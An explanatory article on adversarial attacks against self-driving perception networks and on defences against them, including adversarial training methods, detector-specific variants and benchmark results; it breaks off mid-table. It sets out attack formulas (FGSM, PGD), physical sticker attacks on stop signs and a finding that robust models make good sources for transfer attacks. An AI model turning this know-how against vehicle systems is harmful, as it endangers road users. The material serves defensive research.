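# Adversarial training and gradient masking in the defence of self-driving perception

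## How driving perception works and how adversarial inputs mislead it

Self-driving cars detect lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and signs with neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable weights that engineers fit to labelled images. These networks work well on ordinary road scenes, but small, deliberate changes to the input can make them miss a car or misread a sign. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model get it wrong. One family of defences modifies the network itself. Engineers train it on adversarial examples (adversarial training), penalise unstable behaviour during training (regularisation) or change its architecture. Tests of these defences sometimes overstate their robustness, and one cause is an effect called gradient masking.

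### From a camera frame to the brakes

In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, Dede, Naydenov and colleagues divide the driving software into three modules. Perception extracts the relevant facts from the sensor data, such as whether a frame from the front camera contains a stop sign. Planning calculates a path, and control adjusts the speed and steering.

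The frame is a grid of pixels, each with three brightness values between 0 and 255. It goes first into the backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into features. The backbone is usually convolutional, meaning it slides small learned filters over the image. Some filters respond to edges or dark areas, others to more complex patterns. The detection head turns these features into a long list of candidate boxes, each with a position and size, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a probability for every class of object. One-stage detectors such as the YOLO family do this in a single pass, while two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then classify them.

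Most of the candidate boxes are wrong or duplicates. The system drops every box below a confidence threshold and then applies non-maximum suppression: within each class, it keeps the box with the highest confidence, discards any other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. The threshold turns a continuous score into a yes-or-no decision. With a threshold of 0.5, the system keeps a stop sign that scores 0.52 but drops the same sign at 0.48, so the later stages never receive it.

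Tracking then links the boxes in successive frames into objects with a position and a speed. *Adversarial Tracking* (Wu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. A Kalman filter, a standard statistical estimator, predicts where each known object should appear in the new frame, and a matching algorithm pairs these predictions with the new boxes. To smooth over flickers in detection, the tracker opens a track only after the detector has found the object in a set number of frames, and closes it only after the object has been missing for a set number of frames.

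Tracking makes it harder for an attack to erase an object. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) reports that, with a common tracker configuration, an attack must fool the detector in at least 60 consecutive frames to remove a stop sign from the tracks, and that even a 98% success rate per frame is too low. (If frames were independent, a given run of 60 would succeed about 30% of the time at that rate.) *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) assumes that unreliable attacks have only a limited effect on cars with Kalman-filter tracking, which the open-source driving platforms Apollo and Autoware both use. That assumption seems reasonable for attacks that hide objects, but less so for attacks that create false ones.

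The planner then uses the tracks to choose a trajectory, in this case one that ends before the stop line, and the controller turns it into braking and steering. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) built a test pipeline of this kind from a Kalman-filter tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and standard controllers. In their set-up, a car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake, so it can still stop in time if the detector misses the sign at 40 metres but finds it at 25. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of 53 papers on attacks and defences in autonomous driving, uses the term "semantic gap" for the fact that an error in one component need not make the vehicle drive wrongly. It describes a second gap at the input end of the pipeline, between what an attacker can physically do (put up a sticker, shine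 a laser) and the pixel changes that mislead a network.

Shen and colleagues also wrote that industry used modular designs and built end-to-end networks, in which one model turns an image into a driving decision, only for demonstrations. That division is now less clear. OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system for consumer cars, uses a single network called Supercombo to find the lane lines and the vehicle ahead and to plan the control outputs, according to *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025).

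Perception includes other tasks besides object detection. Segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as road, pavement or sky. Depth estimation uses camera images to work out how far away things are. LiDAR detection finds objects in a laser scanner's 3D point cloud. Lane finding locates the lane markings and the drivable surface.

### What an attack computes

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give a chosen wrong label, and for every network and every sample they studied, they found one that was hard to see. Random noise was much less effective. Noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the handwritten digits still left accuracy at 51%, while tailored changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced it to zero.

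Later work mostly turns the problem round: it fixes the size of the change and looks for the most harmful one. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, slightly simplified, the attacker's problem is

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, y is its correct label and θ is the network's weights. L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is, which training reduces. δ is the change to the image, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The limit ε is the perturbation budget; at 8/255, no pixel value may change by more than 8 of its 255 steps. x + δ is an adversarial example if the model gets it wrong.

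Nobody can try every δ, so attacks follow the gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, contains one number per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses it once:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

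The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is zero), so practically every pixel value moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead and recalculates the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

In this formula, xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit. Attackers often start from a random point within this limit and keep the best of several runs. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from small images of digits and everyday objects, and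 they acknowledged that PGD might miss isolated points with higher loss.

Why should such small changes matter at all? Goodfellow and colleagues gave an explanation that needs only a linear model. Take a score that is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, say the pixels of a 100 × 100 grey image on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.001. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, an attacker raises each input whose weight is negative and lowers each input whose weight is positive. Each pixel then shifts the score by about 0.00003, and all of them shift it the same way:

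0.031 × 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ 0.31

A score of 0.7 falls to 0.39, although no pixel has changed visibly. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.003, a hundredth as much, if all the weights are equal in size. Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM at ε = 0.25, which visibly changes the image but leaves the digit readable, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The argument is exact for a linear model, but for a deep network it holds only approximately and close to the starting image. This is why PGD's repeated small steps usually find more damaging examples than one large step.

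A detector has more outputs to attack than a classifier does. Its loss usually combines errors in the object's class, in whether the box contains any object, and in the box's position and size (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*). An attacker can lower the detector's confidence so that it misses objects, raise it so that it reports objects that aren't there, or change only the label.

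Wu and colleagues' attack makes the detector report objects that do not exist. It raises the confidence of the candidate boxes and shrinks them, which produces many small false detections. In the driving simulator CARLA, with ε = 8 and one gradient step per frame, the attack reduced HOTA, a tracking score that combines detection accuracy with consistency of identity, from 53–56% to 15–17% for trackers that used the YOLOv3 detector. With YOLOv4, HOTA fell to 25–27%. A second score, MOTA, is 1 minus the ratio of errors to real objects. Its worst value was −772.6%, or nearly nine errors for every real object. The Kalman filter did not prevent these errors. A single fixed perturbation for all frames did less damage, partly because it mainly produced false birds (YOLOv3) or chairs (YOLOv4), which vehicle-tracking software often filters out.

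### Who could carry out which attack

Wu and colleagues digitally altered whole frames, using gradients from the detector. Hardly anyone outside a laboratory has that access, so a claim about a defence needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and where the change takes place.

A whole-image perturbation may change every pixel, but only within the budget ε. An adversarial patch is a visible printed or projected pattern confined to one region of the scene. The attacker may use any colour inside that region, so the patch's area limits the attack instead of ε.

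In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and its defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or works on a substitute model, hoping the result carries over (a transfer attack). Nguyen and colleagues add a grey-box case, in which the attacker has partial knowledge. Transfer is possible but far from certain. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits that fooled one small network every time and a second network, with fewer units, 20.3% of the time. Stronger random noise did not fool the second network at all.

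Digital attacks change pixel values after the camera has recorded them. Physical attacks change the scene itself. The change has to be large enough for the camera to register, and it has to keep working after printing and across different distances, viewing angles and lighting conditions.

An outsider at the roadside can put a patch on a sign, a vehicle or the road, but cannot add a whole-image perturbation, because that requires access to the data between camera and network. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, list one such attack, which intercepts the camera data before the operating system processes it. A sticker on the lens, as in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), leaves the sign unchanged, but the attacker has to reach the car. The outsider will normally start from a substitute model. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks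 on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, still argue for white-box tests, because someone could reconstruct a close approximation of the real model by reverse engineering a vehicle, and because a defence should be tested against the strongest attacker available.

Their own experiment is the best-known case of an altered road sign. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier labelled it as a speed limit sign in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. This was a white-box attack on a classifier that received the sign already cropped out of the picture. A car needs a detector, which must find the sign first, and *Adversarial camera stickers* cites a follow-up in which these stickers did not fool state-of-the-art detectors. Shen and colleagues, however, date the first successful physical attacks on camera object detection to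 2018.

### How researchers score the damage

Clean accuracy is a model's performance on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is its performance under a stated attack. Driving tasks need more specific scores than the share of correct labels.

The usual score for detectors is AP50, which counts a predicted box as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes measure 100 × 100 pixels and the predicted one sits 30 pixels to the side, the IoU is 7,000/13,000, or 0.54, and the box is correct. At 40 pixels the IoU is 0.43 and the box is wrong. AP50 combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of real objects found). If a scene has four stop signs, the detector might return four boxes that are, from most to least confident, right, right,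 wrong and right. Precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 3/4, the missed sign contributes 0, and the average is 0.69. If an attack leaves only the first box, AP50 falls to 0.25.

Segmentation uses mIoU, which computes the same ratio for each class's region and averages it over the classes. Suppose a pedestrian covers 40 pixels of a 1,000-pixel image and the road covers the rest. The model marks 30 pixels as pedestrian, 20 of them correctly. The IoU is 20/50 = 0.40 for the pedestrian and 950/980 = 0.97 for the road, so mIoU is 0.68, even though 97% of the pixels have the right label. Because mIoU gives each class equal weight, errors on a small class lower the score substantially even when the model labels a large, easy class well.

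Attack success rate is the share of attacked frames or objects on which the attack achieves its aim. Eykholt and colleagues' rate of 84.8% is the share of frames from the moving car that got the label the attackers wanted. The rate depends heavily on the aim. Nguyen and colleagues mention a study that counted an attack as successful only if it suppressed every box in the image, which is much harder than hiding one sign.

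An attack that is weak on one perception task can be strong on another. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, plain Gaussian noise was the weakest attack on OpenPilot's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead, but it was one of the two most damaging attacks on stop-sign detection with YOLOv8.

Every robust accuracy score also depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it. PGD can miss errors, so the true worst-case accuracy within the budget may be lower than the accuracy measured under PGD. It can be much lower under gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the model's gradients no longer help to find them.

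## How adversarial training works and what it costs

In adversarial training, the training program attacks the network in its current state on each batch of images, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM in 2014. Most later work builds on the version by Mądry and colleagues, who replaced FGSM's single step with PGD and wrote the task as one optimisation problem.

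### The objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss on labelled images. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget:

minimise over θ: E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

E is the average over all pairs of image x and label y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from the previous section, and training solves the outer minimum. The attacker chooses δ after seeing the weights θ, so weights that block one perturbation don't help if another one works.

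For the linear score in the previous section, the inner maximum has an exact formula, because the worst perturbation lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training can therefore reduce the worst-case loss by raising the score on the clean image or by shrinking weights that contribute little to it. A deep network has no such formula, so the program has to search for δ.

### One training iteration

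Researchers usually compare methods on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes. Mądry and colleagues trained on it with a budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps of 2/255. One iteration runs as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of labelled images, say 128.
2. It shifts every pixel value by a random amount between −8 and +8 and then takes seven PGD steps while the weights stay fixed. Each step needs a forward pass, which runs the images through the network to get the loss, and a backward pass, which works out the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. Seven steps of 2 add up to 14, so a value that starts at −5 can still reach the limit at +8.
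3. It runs the attacked images through the network and averages the loss against the correct labels.
4. A last backward pass gives the gradient with respect to the weights, and the program moves the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. It then throws the perturbations away and draws the next batch.

The program has to repeat the attack for every batch because each update changes the network and so changes which perturbations work. It doesn't need several restarts per image, though, since each image gets a new random starting point the next time the program trains on it.

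Step 4 treats the perturbation as a constant, although changing the weights would also change the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for a continuously differentiable loss, the gradient at the exact inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet these conditions, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Even so, the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training, which is evidence that the method works in practice.

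### When the attack misses the worst case

If the true inner maximum for an image is low enough, no perturbation within the budget can fool the network on it. PGD only approximates this maximum, so true worst-case accuracy may be lower than accuracy under PGD.

For very small networks, researchers can measure the gap between accuracy under attack and true robustness. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) computed the exact robustness of networks that classify handwritten digits, using mixed-integer linear programming, which covers every allowed perturbation. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.1, a PGD-trained network scored 97.66% under PGD and 96.7% in the exact calculation, so PGD had missed errors on only about one image in a hundred. The exact method was too slow for a budget of 0.3 or for larger datasets. In those cases the only check is a stronger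 attack, and stronger attacks find more errors. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step PGD used in training and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

A poor approximation does much more harm during training, because the network can learn to resist only the weak attack. Wong and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples that started from the unaltered image. Its accuracy was 85.18% on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. They attribute this to the attack changing each pixel value by the full budget or not at all, so the network never trains on the perturbations in between. Mądry and colleagues saw the same failure at large budgets, but found FGSM a reasonable substitute for PGD at small budgets, where the loss is often close to linear.

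### Cheaper ways to run the attack

PGD training with K steps needs K + 1 forward and K + 1 backward passes for each weight update, compared with one of each in ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that training on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes with ordinary training and 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD training, about seven times as long.

FreeAT computes the gradients for the weights and the pixels in the same backward pass and updates both at once, so an attack step adds almost no computation. But this allows only one attack step per pass. FreeAT therefore trains on each batch m times in a row, so that the perturbation can build up, and divides the number of epochs (passes through the dataset) by m. It starts each new batch with the perturbation from the previous batch, even though the images are different.

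With m = 8 repeats, training took 785 minutes and gave 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.82% accuracy under twenty-step PGD. The PGD-trained network had 87.25% clean accuracy and 45.84% under the same attack. Reducing the repeats to m = 2 raised clean accuracy to 91.45% but lowered accuracy under attack to 33.92%.

Wong and colleagues suspected that FreeAT worked mainly because its perturbation does not start at zero. They went back to single-step training and added a random start:

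δ = random value between −ε and ε, then δ ← δ + α · sign(∇L), cut back to the range −ε to ε

Single-step adversarial training needs two forward and two backward passes per update. The random start alone raised accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 44.01%, and a step size α of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. With α = 16/255, accuracy fell back to 0.00%. A model can also suddenly lose its robustness partway through single-step training, and researchers still use this failure to compare fast methods, as in *SORA* (2026).

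Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 6 minutes with this method, compared with 17 minutes each for FreeAT and PGD training. Mądry and colleagues' original code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. Most of the saving over that code came from a better learning-rate schedule, lower numerical precision and a smaller network rather than from the attack, since these changes sped up PGD training almost as much.

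They concluded that the fast method is as effective as PGD training, but their results only partly support this. In a longer comparison with these speed-ups, PGD training reached 50.69% accuracy under attack in 69 minutes, while the best single-step run reached 46.06% in 12 minutes. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, fast training took 12 hours instead of FreeAT's 52. It matched FreeAT's robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255 (43.4% against 43.3%), but its clean accuracy was lower (60.9% against 64.4%).

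### TRADES and the price of robustness

PGD training uses only attacked images and gives the engineer no direct control over how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added such a control in a method they call TRADES. They start from an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of images that the network gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a perturbation within the budget can push across a decision boundary. In one comparison under twenty-step PGD, the PGD-trained network had 12.7% natural error and 40.3% boundary error, which left 47.0% robust accuracy. The TRADES network had more natural error (15.1%) but much less boundary error (28.3%), which left 56.6% robust accuracy.

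The training loss has a term for each kind of error:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′)) over all x′ within ε of x

Here f(x) is the network's output. The accuracy term, L(f(x), y), compares the output on the clean image with the label. The stability term compares the outputs on the clean and attacked images, and the weight 1/λ sets how much this term counts. The stability term needs no label, so engineers can also compute it on unlabelled images. The attack has to start from slightly noisy images because at x′ = x the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero, so PGD would have no direction to follow.

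Zhang and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 at ten values of 1/λ, which sets the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Increasing 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points (91.3% to 87.0%) and raised robust accuracy by 18.2 points (26.5% to 44.7%). Increasing it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. Between 4 and 5, clean accuracy fell three times as much as robust accuracy rose.

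The table shows the number of passes for one weight update. The TRADES row applies when the program computes the clean output once and reuses it. The weight update then needs a forward and a backward pass for each of the two batches, clean and attacked.

| Method | What the update reduces | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Loss on clean images | 1 | 1 |
| PGD training, K steps | Loss on attacked images | K + 1 (8 for K = 7) | K + 1 (8 for K = 7) |
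| FreeAT | Loss on images with the carried-over perturbation | 1 | 1 |
| Fast single-step training | Loss on images attacked in one step | 2 | 2 |
| TRADES, K steps | Loss on clean images plus weighted change in output | K + 2 (12 for K = 10) | K + 2 (12 for K = 10) |

The total compute also depends on the number of updates. FreeAT uses the least compute per update, but in Wong and colleagues' comparison it needed 80 epochs to reach 45%, while fast training needed 15.

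These papers report results under different attacks, so their scores are hard to compare. RobustBench, described in *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, is a public leaderboard whose maintainers test published models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. In its late 2020 edition, with a budget of about 8/255, Mądry and colleagues' network has 44.04% robust accuracy, fast training 43.21% and TRADES 53.08%, though the networks differ in size. All three scores are lower than in the original papers, but TRADES still scores higher than PGD training.

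### Why clean accuracy falls

Mądry and colleagues' network classified 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Shafahi and colleagues measured a drop from 78.84% to 59.87%. This is a serious drawback for a car, because nearly every frame it processes is unaltered.

Some theorists think the loss is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues give a simple example, adapted from one by Tsipras and colleagues, in which points lie on a line and the correct label flips after every stretch of length ε. A perfect classifier gets every point right when there is no attack, but every point is within ε of a stretch with the other label, so an attacker can always make it fail. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong half the time, but no attack can increase its error, so it is more robust than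 the perfect one.

The main question is whether real images resemble the example, in which the perturbation moves a point to a place where the other label is correct. A stop sign with each pixel changed by 8/255, by contrast, is still a stop sign. If images from different classes always differ by more than twice the budget in at least one pixel value, a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist, and accuracy is lost because training fails to find it.

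Two findings suggest that this failure explains much of the loss. Mądry and colleagues found that a robust decision boundary needs a larger network. Their smallest networks learned to classify clean images under ordinary training, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label. More data also helps. On RobustBench, a very large network (WideResNet-70-16) has 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy when trained without extra data, and 91.10% and 65.87% when trained with it. Both numbers rise, which could not happen if the trade-off were fixed.

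The TRADES experiments show a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy for a given network and dataset. More data can improve both, but clean accuracy still stays below the roughly 95% of ordinary training, so part of the loss may be unavoidable.

### Robust overfitting, data and computing power

Adversarially trained networks also overfit more than ordinary ones. After a certain point in training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. This gradual decline, called robust overfitting, affects PGD training too, unlike the sudden failure of single-step training. Rice, Wong and Kolter described it in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) and remedied it by stopping training early, when robust accuracy on held-out images is highest.

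Early stopping accounts for a good part of the progress that other methods seemed to bring. With early stopping, Rice and colleagues' PGD-trained network reaches 53.42% robust accuracy on RobustBench, slightly more than TRADES and 9 points more than Mądry and colleagues' network. But it is also twice as wide, so not all of the gain comes from stopping early. Early stopping also requires extra computation, because the held-out images have to be attacked repeatedly during training.

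More training images reduce the problem, and the best results use a great many. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces a later copy of the RobustBench table that lists a model trained on an extra 100 million synthetic images, 2,000 times as many as in the CIFAR-10 training set. Developers of driving systems can collect plenty of unlabelled video, which suits methods like TRADES, but their images are much larger than CIFAR-10's, so every pass through the network takes more computation.

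### Protection outside the trained budget

Adversarial training protects against the perturbations the program can generate during training. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 network architectures on ImageNet with FreeAT at a budget of 2/255 and then attacked them with twenty-step PGD at several budgets. ResNet50, a common backbone, had these accuracies:

| Budget of the attack | 0 (clean) | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | 5/255 |
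|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.6% | 45.3% | 31.5% | 20.6% | 13.2% | 8.2% |

A perturbation of 5/255 is still hard to see, but little protection remains against it. Mądry and colleagues found that accuracy on handwritten digits fell even more sharply soon after perturbations exceeded the maximum size used in training.

Adversarial patches are a separate problem because a whole-image budget does not cover them. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that each defence tends to work against particular attacks and that none covers every attack.

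### How far scaling has gone

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network to about 66% by late 2020. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues derived scaling laws, which are formulas that predict robust accuracy from model size and the amount and quality of training data. They found that earlier record models had used more computing power than their robustness required, and a better-balanced model reached 74%.

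Their formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, however large the models become. They estimated a similar limit for people, because some perturbations within the budget change what such a small image appears to show, and so change its correct label, as in Zhang and colleagues' example. The limit therefore comes partly from the benchmark and may differ for large, detailed camera frames.

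Progress since then is harder to establish. In 2026, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party ranking, still ranks a model from a 2023 paper first with 71.1%, but it lists only three results and omits the 74%. On either figure, an attacker with full knowledge of the model can make it misclassify more than a quarter of these small images.

Larger networks alone do not close the gap. In Awad and colleagues' ImageNet tests at 2/255, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of small tiles) with 87 million weights had 36.4% robust accuracy. One with 304 million weights had 36.6%, although the larger network's clean accuracy was 4 points higher.

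### Robust models as a source of attacks

Awad and colleagues' main result concerns transfer attacks. They made adversarial examples on four small architectures and used them against ordinary and adversarially trained versions of eight larger ones. They used 2,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Their attack, momentum integrated gradients (MIG), averages the gradient over copies of the image at different brightness levels, which makes its perturbations transfer better than PGD's.

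| Average accuracy of the attacked models | Ordinary targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Attack made on an ordinary model | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Attack made on a robust model | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Robust targets withstood attacks from ordinary models fairly well, but attacks from other robust models reduced them to 13.2%, lower than the ordinary targets in any row. Awad and colleagues think adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same features. In a photograph of an ostrich, for example, the robust network responded to the head, body and legs, while the ordinary network relied on feather texture and the background. A perturbation that disrupts the bird's shape would then affect every network that relies on that shape. A few such images are not enough to prove this explanation.

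The budget in this test was eight times the training budget, and the robust models all came from the same training method and dataset, which may have made them more alike than models from different companies would be. But older results at the training budget show the same pattern. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 86.0% accuracy against attacks made on an ordinary network and 64.2% against attacks made on a second robust copy. Zhang and colleagues found that a PGD-trained network had 84.4% accuracy against attacks made on an ordinary network and 66.0% against attacks made on a TRADES network. The same team notes on its code page that an attack transferred from a TRADES model won the targeted-attack track of a 2018 competition.

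Adversarial examples made on an ordinary model often worked better than those made on a robust one when the target was an ordinary model from the same family. Examples from an ordinary DenseNet121 reduced an ordinary DenseNet201 to 8.5% accuracy, while examples from a robust DenseNet121 reduced it to 12.0%. Robust source models are most useful to an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture, or who expects the target to be robust too.

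A manufacturer that publishes or leaks a robust perception model therefore gives attackers white-box access to its own cars, and may also give them a good substitute for other manufacturers' robust models and for later versions trained in the same way. Secrecy gives only partial protection, because anyone can download robust image classifiers from RobustBench or train a substitute with a published method. Awad and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so the size of the effect on driving detectors is unknown. Manufacturers can still account for the effect by including robust models among the source models when they test against transfer attacks. In Awad and colleagues' experiment, testing with ordinary source models alone would have put the robust models' accuracy at 48% instead of 13%.

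## Adversarial training of object detectors

Adversarial training uses the same loop for detectors as for classifiers, but a detector has many more outputs to protect because it must find, box and label every object in a street scene. In the published results, detectors lose more clean accuracy than classifiers do and still score low under attack. The reported score for one well-known defence was far too high because it was tested with an attack whose steps were too large.

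### One loss for labels, another for boxes

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, write the loss for an image with K labelled objects as

L_det = Σ l_cls(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ l_box(b̂ᵢ, bᵢ), with i running from 1 to K

Here yᵢ and bᵢ are the true class and box of object i, and ŷᵢ and b̂ᵢ are the detector's predictions. The class loss l_cls measures how wrong the predicted class is, and the box loss l_box measures how far the predicted box is from the true one. Plain adversarial training of a detector replaces the loss L in Mądry and colleagues' objective with L_det.

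Changing a pixel in a way that increases a detector's classification loss can decrease its localization loss. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang (2019) studied this conflict in SSD, an early one-stage detector. Both outputs use features from the same backbone, so a single-step attack on either loss made both the labels and the boxes worse. But the gradients of the two losses with respect to the image differed in size and often in direction.

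If raising one pixel value by one step adds 3 to the class loss and subtracts 2 from the box loss, an attack on the sum of the two losses raises the pixel for a net gain of 1. This makes the object harder to classify but easier to locate. Zhang and Wang argue that such conflicts between the losses, across many pixels, make the combined attack a poor source of training images.

### How MTD, CWAT and RobustDet differ

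Zhang and Wang's own method, MTD (for "multi-task domain"), avoids mixing the two gradients. For each training image, the program does the following:

1. It shifts every pixel value by a random amount within the perturbation budget ε.
2. From there it makes two attacked copies. One takes a single step of size ε that raises the class loss, and the other takes a single step of size ε that raises the box loss. The program cuts both back to the budget.
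3. It calculates L_det for both copies and trains on the one with the higher value.

Zhang and Wang tested SSD on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes of object, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The undefended detector had an AP50 of 72.1 out of 100 on clean images and 1.5 under an attack on the class loss. Training on the combined loss gave 38.7 on clean images and 18.3 under attack, while MTD gave 48.0 and 29.1. For small steps, the gradient of the combined loss, L_det, is by definition the direction that raises it fastest, so MTD's advantage probably did not come from finding images with a higher loss. Zhang and Wang suggest that MTD does better because it keeps the two tasks from interfering with each other.

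The two tasks overlap enough that, in their results, a detector trained only on attacks against the box loss scored 23.7 under the class attack, slightly more than the 21.8 scored by a detector trained on the class attack.

CWAT, which Chen, Kung and Chen proposed in 2021, deals with a different imbalance. If a street scene contains nine cars and one pedestrian, the cars supply most of the loss, and the attack spends most of its budget on them. The network then gets little practice at resisting attacks on pedestrians. CWAT gives each object a weight wᵢ that depends on how many objects of its class are in the image:

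L_cwa = Σ wᵢ · l_cls(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ wᵢ · l_box(b̂ᵢ, bᵢ)

For example, if an image contains nine cars and one pedestrian, and the weights within each class add up to 1, each car counts for one-ninth and the pedestrian counts as much as all the cars together.

Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, looked for the problem in the network rather than in the training images. They took an adversarially trained detector, trained it a little further on clean images and measured its loss on attacked ones, then did the reverse. For most images, learning from one kind raised the loss on the other. They concluded that a single set of weights cannot serve both kinds well, and designed a detector, RobustDet, that changes its weights to suit the input. (Li and colleagues call it AARD.)

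RobustDet first passes the image through an adversarial-image discriminator, a network that Dong and colleagues trained to tell clean images from attacked ones. The discriminator produces M probabilities π₁ to π_M. Each convolutional layer holds M versions of its filters and mixes them in these proportions:

θ = π₁θ₁ + π₂θ₂ + … + π_Mθ_M

The detector therefore applies different mixtures of filters to clean and attacked images. Dong and colleagues recognised that an attacker could target the discriminator too, so they added a training loss that pushes its outputs for the two kinds of image apart by a set margin. A second version also trains the network to reconstruct the clean image from the features of the attacked one.

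On VOC, RobustDet's reported clean AP50 was 75.4, only 2.1 points below the undefended SSD, and it scored 41.5 under the class attack. The reconstruction version scored 45.9. No earlier method had come close to combining such high clean and robust scores.

### The same detectors under smaller steps

Li and colleagues then compared the three methods in the same test on VOC. They trained on 16,551 images and tested on 4,952, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 20 PGD steps. They ran white-box attacks on the class loss, the box loss and CWAT's weighted loss, each computing gradients through the whole detector.

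The important change was the step size. Earlier papers had used FGSM, or PGD with steps as large as the whole budget. With a budget of 8/255, such an attack can change a pixel value only by −8, 0 or +8 if it starts from the unaltered image. Li and colleagues tried steps from a tenth of the budget up to the full budget and chose a quarter, 2/255, because attacks with that step size did the most damage.

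| AP50 on VOC | Undefended | Plain adversarial training | MTD | CWAT | RobustDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, clean images | 76.2 | 54.8 | 55.3 | 54.2 | 75.4 |
| SSD, class attack | 1.3 | 20.7 | 19.6 | 21.0 | 0.7 |
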